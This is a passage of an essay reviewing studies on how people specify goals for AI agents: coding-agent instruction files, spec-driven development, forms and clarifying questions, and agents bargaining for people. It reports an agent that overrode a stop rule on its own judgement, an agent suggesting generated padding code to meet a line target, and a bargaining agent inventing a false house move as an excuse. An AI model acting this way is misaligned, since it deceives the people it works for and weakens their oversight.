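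The descriptions seem to have mattered much more than the files. When the researchers rewrote the SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a file rose from 57.0 to 70.8 per cent and Qwen3's from 30.3 to 46.9 per cent. These gains are about six times the average gain from a developer-written file. But the AI that wrote the descriptions had seen the accepted solution. The researchers told it not to give the solution away, but to include details such as the exact wording of any error messages. The people who reported the problems couldn't have known all of this, so having them fill in a form would have raised success rates less.

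A more serious limit is that the study judged success by tests of what the program does. If a project's instruction file says to report errors through the project's own logging function, an agent that prints them on the screen instead may still pass every test. The researchers told the AI that wrote the tests to avoid incidental details, such as function names, unless the task description required them. They also loosened the tests for 25 tasks by hand. These steps were fair to agents working without a file, but they meant an agent could break most of a project's rules and still succeed. The study therefore measured task completion well, but it hardly measured whether agents followed the project's rules, which is what many instruction files are for.

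Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention. Their results support leaving out the overviews. The main evidence for including conventions is that agents used the tools they were told to use, but remembering a tool is easier than following a dozen rules at once. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a harder test, ANCHOR, which sets rules for what an agent may change, which tools it may use and how it must report its work. The best system complied with 70.1 per cent of individual items, and only 19.0 per cent of tasks passed on every item.

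### Time and tokens

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, reached a more favourable result by measuring time and token use instead. They had Codex redo 124 small changes from 10 projects, with and without each project's instruction file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, or 28.64 per cent, and the median number of tokens the model wrote fell by 16.58 per cent. Total tokens hardly changed, because most of them are text that the model reads.

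Lulla and colleagues checked 50 of the results to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct, so their study doesn't show whether the faster agent still did the job properly. They also chose projects whose instruction files covered conventions, structure and purpose, so the average file may be less helpful.

It is unclear why one study found savings and the other found extra costs. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that the results differ because the two groups used different agents. But both groups tested Codex, and in Gloaguen and colleagues' study it took more steps on average with a file. Task size may be a better explanation. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, where finding the right place to edit may be most of the work.

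Khatri's own experiment found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, but it covered only 17 tasks and would have missed even a 30-point difference almost half the time. A more informative result came from the opshin project, whose instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and the time per task fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds.

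Khatri noticed this only after looking through the results, and it rests on five tasks, but it makes sense because the agent could find out that the tests were slow only by running them. A line warning about slow tests is more useful than a page about folders, just as "the lift is often broken and I have a pram" is more useful to a letting agent than a description of the city.

### Writing the specification first

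In spec-driven development, people and agents write a specification before the agent writes any code. With GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, the agent produces a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, then starts programming. The user can correct each document along the way. The specification is close to an objective form, except that the agent usually writes the first draft.

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who use spec-driven development, eight of whom had built tools for it. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, also analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active public projects.

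Some participants valued writing specifications because it helped them think. One said that the "act of authoring a specification clarifies the objective even to yourself." Others discovered what they had not yet decided when they read the agent's draft. Most also thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit compared the method with direct prompting and reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and that after months of use they "couldn't prove it improved the code."

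Specifications also go out of date. Suppose a specification has a website log users out after 30 minutes, and a programmer later changes the limit to 60 in the code but doesn't update the specification. The next agent to read it may change the limit back. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with 320 runs in which agents had an outdated instruction file that conflicted with the existing code. The agents followed the file in 90.1 per cent of their choices unless somebody corrected them. A renter could have the same problem if their instruction file still lists "two bedrooms" after a flatmate moves out.

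In the public projects, 81.5 per cent of specification files had only one recorded change. Many were records of finished work that nobody meant to update, and the count missed changes made before a file was moved, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean the files were neglected.

Checking was often weak too. Most participants who used other people's tools read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. They checked the code mainly with tests that agents had written. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can appear in all three, and every test will still pass. The checks participants described took place when a change was finished, and participants who wanted to catch later decay had to build their own.

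An explicit rule to stop may not be enough when the agent has to enforce it on itself. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, an agent compared the project's files after each block of tasks and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11. Continuing may often have been sensible, since most of the changes came from the authors' own requests or from other software, but the agent decided for itself when to apply the rule.

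Better specifications are associated with a smaller share of changes spent on fixing bugs. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications of 114 public projects against an international standard for requirements. Bug fixes made up 11.8 per cent of recorded changes in the top-scoring third of projects, compared with 20.4 per cent in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors against 3, and larger teams may write both better specifications and better code. The researchers also warn that people can fill in every section of a template and still leave their assumptions unstated, which was a common problem with requirements long before AI.

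### A form that people fill in

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) compared forms with direct prompting in a controlled experiment. The study randomly assigned 72 people who had studied requirements engineering to one of three groups. Everyone used ChatGPT-4o to write a short program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether there were enough resources to meet a set of requests.

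One group could start prompting immediately. A second group first filled in a short form about the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. A third filled in a longer form with separate fields for rules that must always hold, things the program must not do, unusual cases and how to break ties. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program and compared the results with the participants' predictions.

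| Before prompting | Tests failed, on average | Error in people's predictions of their success |
|---|---|---|
| No form | 21.5 of 33 | 22.8 points too high |
| Short form | 19.7 of 33 | 5.7 points too high |
| Long form | 11.4 of 33 | 22.2 points too low |

The long form cut failures by almost half, while the short form had little effect. A simple comparison of the three groups gave p < 0.001. With adjustment for the task, the long form reduced failures by 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 76 per cent), but this result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.205). The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

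This is the most direct evidence so far that a form can get useful information from people, because the participants wrote the answers themselves. It also supports splitting the "constraints" field, since the short form had a single box for constraints and had little effect.

These results call for caution because the researchers based the hidden tests partly on "plausible domain rules" that the task description didn't state. They sorted the tests into categories such as tie-breaking and unusual cases, and the long form had fields for the same categories, which gave participants hints about what the tests would cover. The participants had no meetings of their own to schedule, so their scores show how well they anticipated the researchers' rules, whereas a renter has to work out their own wishes.

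Onagh and Nayebi adjusted for how much people prompted the AI, but this adjustment does not account for the extra thinking that a longer form requires. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may fill more of these gaps without help.

The experiment can't show which fields affected the results. Specifications with acceptance criteria had more failures, but it would be odd if the criteria caused them. The likelier explanation is that the short form, as printed, has a field for acceptance criteria and the long form does not. Similarly, prohibitions may look useful partly because they come from the form that did best.

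The researchers also describe the long form as improving people's judgement of their own code, but people who used it underestimated their code by as much as people with no form overestimated it. Underestimating is safer if it leads people to check more, though they may also throw away good programs.

### A form that the agent fills in

If the agent completes the form itself, the principal saves time but may not do any of the thinking. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports a comparison in which no person did this thinking. Agents added 32 features to five software projects, either going straight to the code or first writing a specification, plan and task list. Software approved the plans automatically.

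An AI judge gave the results an average of 3.46 out of 5 without the documents and 3.51 with them. Scores were lower with the documents in two of the five projects. The agents that wrote documents had up to 90 minutes, instead of 40, so the small average gain may have come from the extra time.

A difference of 0.05 from this judge means little. The same judge scored a version of the workflow with extra checks 0.15 points higher than the version without them. But when people compared six pairs of results without knowing which was which, they voted 19 to 8 for the version without the checks, with 33 ties.

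An agent-written specification can help when the agent has a way to find out what is correct. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs without seeing their code, using each program's documentation and a working copy they could run. In one condition, one agent first experimented with the copy and wrote down how it behaved, including its error messages and unusual cases. Another agent then wrote the code using these notes. Across four models, this raised the share of tests passed by 6.9 to 21.3 per cent compared with a single agent that did everything in one go.

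In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent working alone and without notes listed all of a program's functions near the start but never mentioned six groups of them again. It left those six groups out of the finished program, which failed 126 tests. A written specification would have kept the list of those functions available to the agent.

The agent could use the working copy to answer any question it thought to try, but an agent working for a renter has no equivalent. It can learn from a traffic map that a street is noisy, but it can't look up how much the renter minds. If it fills in a form from the request "find me a flat" and nobody corrects the answers, the form contains no new information about the renter, though it may still help the agent remember its plan.

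*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students on a university course who had a week to build an application with coding agents. The rules required a specification for each part before the code, and at least 100,000 lines of code in all. The students let agents write the specifications.

Agents committed 69 per cent of the 277 specifications to the projects' records. The students declared only three as handwritten, and the rest had no declared origin. Some requests for a specification were detailed, but the shortest was four words in the original language, which the researchers translate as "you can write the spec".

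The agents' specifications looked more complete than those of undeclared origin. Their median length was 677 words, compared with 197, and 91 per cent had acceptance criteria, compared with 73 per cent. But when the researchers surveyed 33 of the students, only 33 per cent agreed that the specification was truly theirs, and 48 per cent agreed that it described the system they had wanted.

The specifications were also loosely connected to the code. One in seven was recorded at the same time as the code it was supposed to precede, and one team rewrote its project's history to backdate its specifications. Only 39 per cent of the added lines came from changes linked to an existing specification, although two projects padded with unused code lowered this figure. Being able to trace code to a specification did not show that the code was useful. One team could trace every line, but 99.5 per cent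 of its code consisted of generated functions and the script that made them, none of which the application used. A student had asked how to reach 100,000 lines, and the agent had suggested generating them automatically.

The rushed deadline and the line target make this an unusually bad setting, and no group of students had to write their own specifications. Students on teams with more agent-written specifications did not report less ownership of the code, but this is a weak test because nearly every team delegated most of the work. Students who had read more of the generated code reported more ownership and knew the code better, but that may be because the more confident programmers read more of it.

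Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of a specification comes from people working out their goals before they delegate. They propose an experiment with three conditions: no specification, a specification that the agent reads, and a specification that a person writes but the agent never sees. If the last two worked equally well, working out the goals would matter more than giving the agent the specification.

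In Onagh and Nayebi's data, people who filled in a form but put little of it into their prompts failed an average of 19.5 tests, compared with 14.1 for those who used more of it. This weakly suggests that thinking through the answers isn't enough and that the AI needs to read them too. But the difference was not statistically significant, and people chose for themselves how much to copy.

Reading and correcting a draft may preserve much of the benefit, as some of the practitioners found, but people are tempted to skim a long draft. A renter could ask the agent to mark each line of the form as something the renter said, something the agent looked up, or a guess. The renter would then have to read only the guesses, and would be unlikely to miss one like "noise: not important".

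## Forms and questions compared with a free prompt

A fair test of forms would use people's own decisions, equal time and the same AI, and would judge the result against what each person wanted. No study so far meets all four conditions. Onagh and Nayebi came close, but their participants had no meetings of their own to schedule. The other direct comparisons meet some of the conditions, and how much they prove depends mostly on who supplied the details and who judged the results.

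### Guided questions instead of a blank box

Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, in *Thinking Inside the Box*, had 12 people from a university community use Gemini 3.1 Pro to build two small web pages, an encyclopedia of fantasy creatures and a guide to imaginary planets. (A different Agarwal's team interviewed users of spec-driven development.) Each person built one page from a free prompt and the other with guided questions, and the researchers varied the order.

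In the guided version, people described the page in one to three sentences and could list the facts it should show, such as a creature's habitat. The AI then wrote multiple-choice questions, each with a box for comments, in five fixed categories:

- where and when people would use the page
- its tone
- what visitors should be able to do on it
- what should stand out
- what to avoid

Software turned the answers into one long prompt, and Gemini wrote the page from that.

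The guided version took an average of 15.6 minutes longer (95 per cent confidence interval 8.4 to 25.9), and people typed about 24 fewer words when asking for changes. The researchers describe this as fewer revisions, but they counted words, not revisions. Typing 24 words takes less than a minute, although each revision also means waiting for a new page and looking it over. The sessions were meant to last about 25 minutes, so people who had spent a long time on questions may have had less patience for revising.

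People rated how well each page reflected their intentions, and the two averages differed by only 0.08 points on a five-point scale. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point in either direction. Nobody systematically rated the finished pages, so it isn't known whether the guided ones were better.

Eight of the 12 participants still preferred the guided questions, and ten described thinking harder about what the page should contain. But seven found the process slow, and one of them disliked not being able to see where it was going. Four noticed questions that repeated earlier ones. Four felt that the questions limited their creativity, and one of these wanted to add their own thoughts instead of choosing from the system's suggestions. This last complaint fits the experiments by Bond and colleagues, in which students who saw sample objectives missed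 more of their own. However, three participants said the options gave them ideas.

Fifteen minutes is a long time to spend on a practice web page that nobody will visit, so the form may not be worth filling in for this experiment. The same form could still be worthwhile in a real search for a flat, because fifteen minutes is very little compared with the year the renter will live there.

### Forms that the AI fills in first

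A form takes less time if the AI drafts the answers. *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) tested this with 50 people who brought their own tasks, which is rare in this research. The form has eight fields: what, why, who, when, where, how, how much, and how the result should feel. The user writes one sentence for the first field, and an AI fills in the other seven.

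Everyone sent three versions of the same request to their usual chatbot, in the same order and in a new chat each time, and rated the results:

| Request | Average satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.16 |
| The form as the AI filled it in | 3.66 |
| The form after the user had corrected it | 4.04 |

The first gain, of 0.50, came before the user had added anything to the original sentence, and the AI had guessed the rest. Only the second gain, of 0.38, could reflect new information from the user. Even that may be partly due to the fixed order, because by the third attempt people had read two answers to their own question and probably had a better idea of what they wanted.

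The rounds of interaction people needed fell from 4.05 to 1.62, and 82 per cent of people changed at most two of the eight fields. The small number of changes may mean that the AI guessed well, as Peng infers, but people also leave plausible defaults alone, just as some programmers only skim the specifications their agents write. Peng is affiliated with the company whose name is on the tool that filled in the forms, and the participants knew which version they were rating.

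A larger part of the same study involved no users. Three models answered 60 requests, such as writing a travel guide to Tokyo, in three languages and six formats. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated how well each answer fitted what the user probably wanted. Answers to forms filled in by the AI averaged 4.93 out of 5, against 4.46 for answers to single sentences. Both kinds of request began with the same sentence, so the higher score can't come from extra information about what the user wanted. More likely, fuller requests produce fuller answers, which the judge prefers.

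The gain also varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.01 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o improved by about 0.2. Peng plausibly suggests that structure makes up for weakness in a model, but Claude already averaged 4.78 on the single sentences and had almost no room to improve.

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger effects from a tool that questions the user and then writes the prompt. Prompts contained 91 per cent of the recommended elements with the tool and 42 per cent without it, but the researchers drew up the list of elements and built the tool to include them all. With the tool, each participant got a satisfactory answer from the chatbot in one turn, compared with one to twelve turns without it, not counting the turns spent answering the tool's questions. The study had four participants, and the researchers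 call it exploratory.

### Details that only the researchers knew

The most quotable figures come from Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, which compares three ways of making the same request. A raw prompt was short and basic. A checklist prompt added a role or rules, some context and a format for the answer. In the third version, the model first asked up to three clarifying questions. Three researchers each ran one chatbot through eight tasks in summarising, explaining, planning and coding, and scored the answers out of 8:

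| | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prompt | 5.62 | 6.00 | 5.38 | 5.67 |
| Checklist prompt | 7.88 | 7.25 | 7.38 | 7.50 |
| Clarifying questions | 7.12 | 7.38 | 5.50 | 6.67 |

The study was meant to hold the content of each task fixed, but the prompts in its appendix differ in content. One raw prompt was "Plan a vacation in Europe." The checklist version specified seven days for two adults on about $2,500, with art, walkable cities, vegetarian food and no driving. For coding, the checklist version specified a Python program that tests whether a piece of text is a palindrome, but the raw prompt was "Generate code for user input", which gave no hint of that task.

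As with the flat and the noise, these scores show mainly that a chatbot does better when it has more information. The researchers invented the details, and a real traveller might have mentioned the vegetarian food in a raw prompt anyway, or forgotten it when filling in a checklist.

The scoring adds to the problem. The researchers scored the answers themselves instead of using independent raters who didn't know which prompt produced each answer. One of the four criteria was whether the answer followed the stated constraints, and the raw prompts stated hardly any. Raw prompts also count as needing only one turn, because nobody followed up on poor answers as a real user would.

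Comparing checklists with clarifying questions is a little more informative, because both gave the model extra details. Claude did slightly better with questions than with checklists, and Grok did much worse. Ghosh notes that Grok often asked relevant questions and then strayed from the task in its answer, so asking good questions does not guarantee that a model will use the replies.

### From better requirements to better results

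An earlier trial assessed the quality of requests separately from the quality of results. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained people to write complete requests without a form. Their 30 participants had little or no background in language technology. Before and after training, participants wrote prompts to recreate a working game and a working chatbot they had been shown, such as a customised tic-tac-toe and a travel adviser.

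The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to 40 minutes of practice in writing requirements. A tutor program gave hints about whatever they had missed or got wrong, and showed them a well-worded version of each requirement once they had found it. It could also interpret their wording too literally, so a learner who wrote "Use keys to move pieces" might get a version of Tetris in which the pieces could move upwards. The other half watched a 20-minute video on prompting and then practised with ChatGPT.

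For each prompt, the researchers measured the share of known requirements that it stated correctly. They then gave the prompt to GPT-4o and measured the share of intended features that appeared in the result. The average of the two scores rose by 19.1 percentage points after requirement training, from 21.9 to 40.9 per cent, and by 0.7 points after ordinary training.

Within the trained group, requirement quality rose by 25.4 points and output quality by 12.7, so output quality improved only about half as much as requirement quality. GPT-4o probably supplied some features without being asked and failed to build others that people had asked for. Across all the prompts, the two scores correlated at 0.71, rising to 0.80 when the researchers gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a stronger model at the time. Better models may therefore make a complete request more valuable, because they carry out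 more of it.

Output quality tended to be lower when more requirements were missing (correlation −0.49), but it had almost no correlation with the number of inaccurate requirements (0.05). Ma and colleagues conclude that models can correct inaccurate requirements but struggle to fill in missing ones. The difference may be partly due to how rare inaccuracies were, at 0.6 per participant compared with 4.4 omissions.

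A further test supports their conclusion better. The researchers ran every prompt through a prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites requests to suit a model. It often added a message for tied games, a feature most such games have, but in 51 opportunities it never added the unusual requirement to cross out the winning cells. Even with the optimiser, people with ordinary training gained only 7.3 points. Software can tidy up a request and add what most people would want, but somebody still has to ask each user what they want in particular.

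The trial is stronger evidence for complete requests than for forms. Participants were copying something in front of them, so they had to notice and describe features, not work out their own wishes. Even so, the trained group averaged only 41 per cent, and the best score was 63. That group spent 19 minutes on the final test, against 14 for the other group, and wrote much longer prompts. Some of the benefit may have come from learning that a request takes more effort than people expect. Bond and colleagues conveyed the same lesson in their experiment with a one-paragraph warning.

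### Letting the AI ask the questions

People are the best judges of whether an AI has understood them, and Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) designed their experiment in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* around this. Many studies of clarifying questions use a simulated user, but they recruited 388 people and asked each about one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

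Some people had up to five minutes to describe their views in a prompt. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which chose each question based on their earlier answers. Depending on the group, the questions were open-ended, yes-or-no or about specific cases to judge. For articles only, two more groups labelled real examples as interesting or not. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what each person had told it. Surrogates faced the same kind of test when they predicted patients' wishes.

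When GPT-4 put the chance that someone would want to read an article at 80 per cent, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers measured minute by minute how far this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information, and took the area under the curve. By that measure, open-ended questions beat written prompts for articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the loaf of bread. They also beat labelled examples.

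The area depends on how quickly the predictions improve as well as how accurate they become. Suppose two methods both end up 0.10 above the starting score after five minutes. If one improves steadily, its area is 0.25. If the other makes all its improvement in the first minute, its area is 0.45, which is 80 per cent higher even though the final accuracy is the same. When Li and colleagues looked only at the final predictions, the questions generally still did better, but the improvement was not always statistically significant. Early improvement matters for a quick request to a chatbot, but a renter whose agent will search for three weeks can spend the full five minutes, so the final score is more relevant.

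The questions were also no harder than writing. People rated them as equally or less demanding, and found yes-or-no questions and labelling the easiest.

Like the business students, people who wrote prompts didn't notice what they had left out until they saw it, which may be the most useful finding for this subject. On average, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. For the loaf of bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One person wrote that email addresses should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information.

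GPT-4 is now very old. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, the result for articles still held, but the result for email addresses was weaker because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. For example, one person said that an address didn't need a dot after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address with one. GPT-4 had predicted that the person would accept it, but GPT-4o had not.

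Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new participants and a model from 2026. Today's models probably ask better questions, but they also get more out of a short prompt, so the gap could have grown or shrunk.

### Less checking afterwards

Questions affect the person who answers them as well as the AI. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat in Chicago or a smart lock for a front door. Half the participants first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Everyone then read sets of three recommendations the researchers had prepared. Two in each set broke a stated requirement. For example, a lock that had to be fitted within a week would take two weeks to arrive.

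| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better. They also accepted recommendations more often, which was partly reasonable because their recommendations followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's followed preferences picked at random. But the faulty recommendations broke a requirement that was on the screen the whole time.

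If people accept 52 per cent of faulty recommendations instead of 39, the questions have to cut the number of faulty recommendations by about a quarter (39 ÷ 52 = 0.75) to keep the number that people accept the same. Clarifying questions may well cut them by more than that when a request is vague, but are less likely to when the AI already has the requirement and overlooks it, as in this experiment.

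People also missed faults more easily in the parts of a recommendation that the questions had covered. They accepted 60 per cent of the recommendations with a fault in one of those parts and 43 per cent of those with a fault elsewhere. Someone who has said they would rather fit the lock themselves may see that the assistant has respected this and not check the delivery date. The evidence that questions make people overlook errors in general is weaker. People named the fault in 30 per cent of faulty recommendations after questions and in 38 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

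Zheng and colleagues describe a conversation, but they wrote the questions in advance with two options each, so their participants in effect filled in a very short form. A longer form could make people feel even better understood, and a renter who has spent fifteen minutes on one may barely glance at the lease. Printing the renter's limits beside the lease wouldn't be enough, since the study's participants could see their own limits. Software should therefore compare the rent and the length of the lease with the renter's answers on the form.

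### Fixed forms and adaptive questions

A fixed form has the same questions for everyone, while an adaptive interviewer chooses its next question based on the last answer. No experiment seems to have compared the two on the same task with a modern AI. The available evidence comes from studies that compared each with something else.

A fixed form covers a more predictable set of topics than an AI interviewer, which can follow one answer too far. This happened when Li and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open model, in place of GPT-4. After one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral's questions turned to emergency planning, food storage and water purification. More than ten turns later, the user begged to talk about running instead, and Mixtral's reply was a question about articles on how running builds resilience in emergencies. A newer model would probably do better, but a fixed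 form rules out this mistake because its questions don't depend on earlier answers.

However, a form covers only what its designer thought of. If a renter mentions a cello, an interviewer can ask when they practise and whether the neighbours will hear. A box for every category doesn't guarantee coverage either, as the business students showed.

An adaptive interviewer should take less of the principal's time, because it can skip questions that earlier answers have settled, but it has to keep track of those answers. The system that Agarwal and colleagues built tailored its questions to each project and still repeated itself. They suggest asking fewer, more targeted questions instead of taking everyone through the same categories. The advantage of a fixed form is that people can reuse it. For example, a renter who has written down who may see their bank statements doesn't have to answer questions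 about it before every search.

Neither kind of question replaces the chance to react to a draft. People who used the free prompt to build a web page liked seeing something quickly, even when it needed more changes. The prompt writers in the experiment on articles realised how much they had left out only when they saw real headlines. Some designers now combine questions with drafts. The chatbot in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) shows its current answer in one column and its clarifying questions in another. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes a prototype whose AI-generated interface has twelve built-in ways of drawing out preferences that people might not otherwise form or express.

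A flat search could combine a form, follow-up questions and the renter's reactions to actual flats. The form would cover spending, access and approval, which AI agents seldom ask about. The agent could then ask a few questions about anything unusual in the answers. Tastes can wait until the renter sees the first three flats, because the renter will mention dislikes such as a dark kitchen then.

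## AI agents that bargain from people's instructions

When an AI agent bargains for somebody, the price gives a measure in money of how well it did. Suppose a landlord would let a flat for £1,250 a month or more, and a renter would pay up to £1,400 for it. The £150 between those limits is the surplus. If the agents settle on £1,300, the renter keeps £100 of it and the landlord £50. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. With b for the buyer's limit, s for the seller's and p for the price,

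buyer's gain = b − p, seller's gain = p − s, total gain = b − s

The price doesn't change the total gain from a deal, so a renter whose instructions lower the rent by £50 gains exactly what the landlord loses. If forms only helped people win better prices, giving everyone a form would leave people no better off on average. Both sides can gain only if better instructions lead to more agreements or to better-matched ones.

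### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The researchers turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

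Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. People rated their results in all four before learning which one was real.

In the real market the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. People rated the fairness of their deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. They were broadly satisfied with their agents, and 46 per cent would have paid for such a service. But only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey, and they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the model, so the public might be less satisfied.

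Some people had asked for a gentle agent and others for a tough one. One buyer told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The researchers had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared their results with everyone else's.

| | Effect of the stronger model | Effect of asking for hard bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more (p = 0.001) | Not reported |
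| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 points higher (p = 0.057) | 5.2 points higher (p = 0.43) |
| Price received | $2.68 higher (p = 0.030) | $0.95 higher, allowing for asking prices (p = 0.275) |
| Price paid | $2.45 lower (p = 0.015) | $0.56 higher (p = 0.778) |

The average person took part in between five and six deals per market, so two more deals is a large difference. Saving an eighth of the average $20 price, or $2.50, is also worthwhile. Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

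The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than it appears. The researchers assigned the models at random and could compare the same person's results with both. They didn't assign bargaining styles, so they had to compare different people selling different things, which gives much less precise estimates. For buyers, the p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from paying roughly $3.40 less to paying $4.50 more, a range that includes a saving as large as the stronger model's.

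The adjustment for asking prices may also have removed part of the effect that the researchers were looking for. Before the adjustment, aggressive sellers' goods went for about $6 more, and these sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher. They may have owned better things, but naming a high price is one of the main ways to bargain hard. The opening price seems to have mattered in one example. With the same instructions from the same owner, Opus advertised a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several agents bid, while Haiku advertised it at $40 and sold it for $35.

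People hardly noticed what a weak agent cost them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Asking people how satisfied they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent, or the form it worked from, got them a good price.

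Prices can also be misleading. One man came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him the exact model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had guessed his taste so accurately, but Claude evidently didn't know he already had one. If the agent paid a fair price, the trade looks good in the price statistics, although a second identical snowboard is worth very little to most people. An interview that asks only what people want will miss this kind of fact. A form could ask, "What do you already have that would make a purchase pointless?" A renter who owns furniture should get the same question before an agent pays extra for a furnished flat. Asking the man to approve the purchase would also have worked, and would have caught problems that no designer thought of.

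Everyone who traded in the experiment was interviewed first, so the results can't show how much the interview helped. Ten minutes of questions was enough for agents to make deals that people liked, but a few lines typed into an empty text box might also have been enough.

### One car and many sets of instructions

Anthropic acknowledges that its result on instructions is somewhat in tension with an earlier experiment. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that would bargain over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Each person wrote one set for a buyer and one for a seller. The seller could instead trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could instead buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal left $4,000 to divide. Each person's bonus increased with how much of that their agents won.

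The participants therefore all had the same goal and the same facts. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Yet the results varied widely. Many agents got nothing, and another cluster got an even split.

*Agentic Interactions* (Bronevetsky, 2026), a summary of a talk by Imas, reports that who wrote the instructions accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in results. The writers' measured traits explained 17 per cent, and differences among the instructions themselves explained 63 per cent. These two figures overlap because a person's traits affect what they write.

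The 73 per cent covers the people who wrote instructions on both sides of the deal, so a buyer's own instructions account for only part of it. The researchers also gave everybody the same car, information and goal, which left little besides the instructions and chance to cause variation. In a real market, where vehicles differ in model and condition, the same differences in wording would account for a much smaller share of the variation, even if they were worth just as many dollars.

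Although people delegated to the same AI, the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports "if anything, greater dispersion" in their results than when they bargained for themselves. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* puts the variance 16.5 per cent higher, so a typical result was only about 8 per cent further from the average. eLLMo, which sells simulated customers, somewhat overstates the importance of this difference. The drop in even splits is more striking. eLLMo reports that about 35 per cent of human pairs split the surplus evenly, compared with about 14 per cent of AI pairs.

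Bronevetsky lists demographics, behaviour in economic games and negotiating experience as the strongest predictors among the traits the researchers measured. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men as sellers when bargaining in person, but their selling agents did better than men's. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, so the difference must have come from the text.

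Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues your goal "machine fluency". They think differences in this ability could become a new source of inequality, as differences in literacy once were. The idea is plausible, but one person may get better results than another through a lucky choice of words. To show that people differ in lasting skill, researchers would need to have the same people instruct agents for several unrelated tasks and see whether the same ones kept doing well.

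Their other term, "specification hazard", is the risk to the principal from what an AI agent will do in the gaps that an underspecified instruction leaves. An employer can't write a contract that covers every situation, but can use pay to give an employee a reason to act well in the gaps. Pay gives an AI agent no such reason. Where its instructions run out, it falls back on tendencies from its training that the principal can't inspect. A seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible" might, for example, treat a quick and friendly agreement as the best deal. In the office market, an agent arranging for a colleague to spend a day with somebody's dog filled a gap by apologising for a slow reply and blaming a house move that had never happened.

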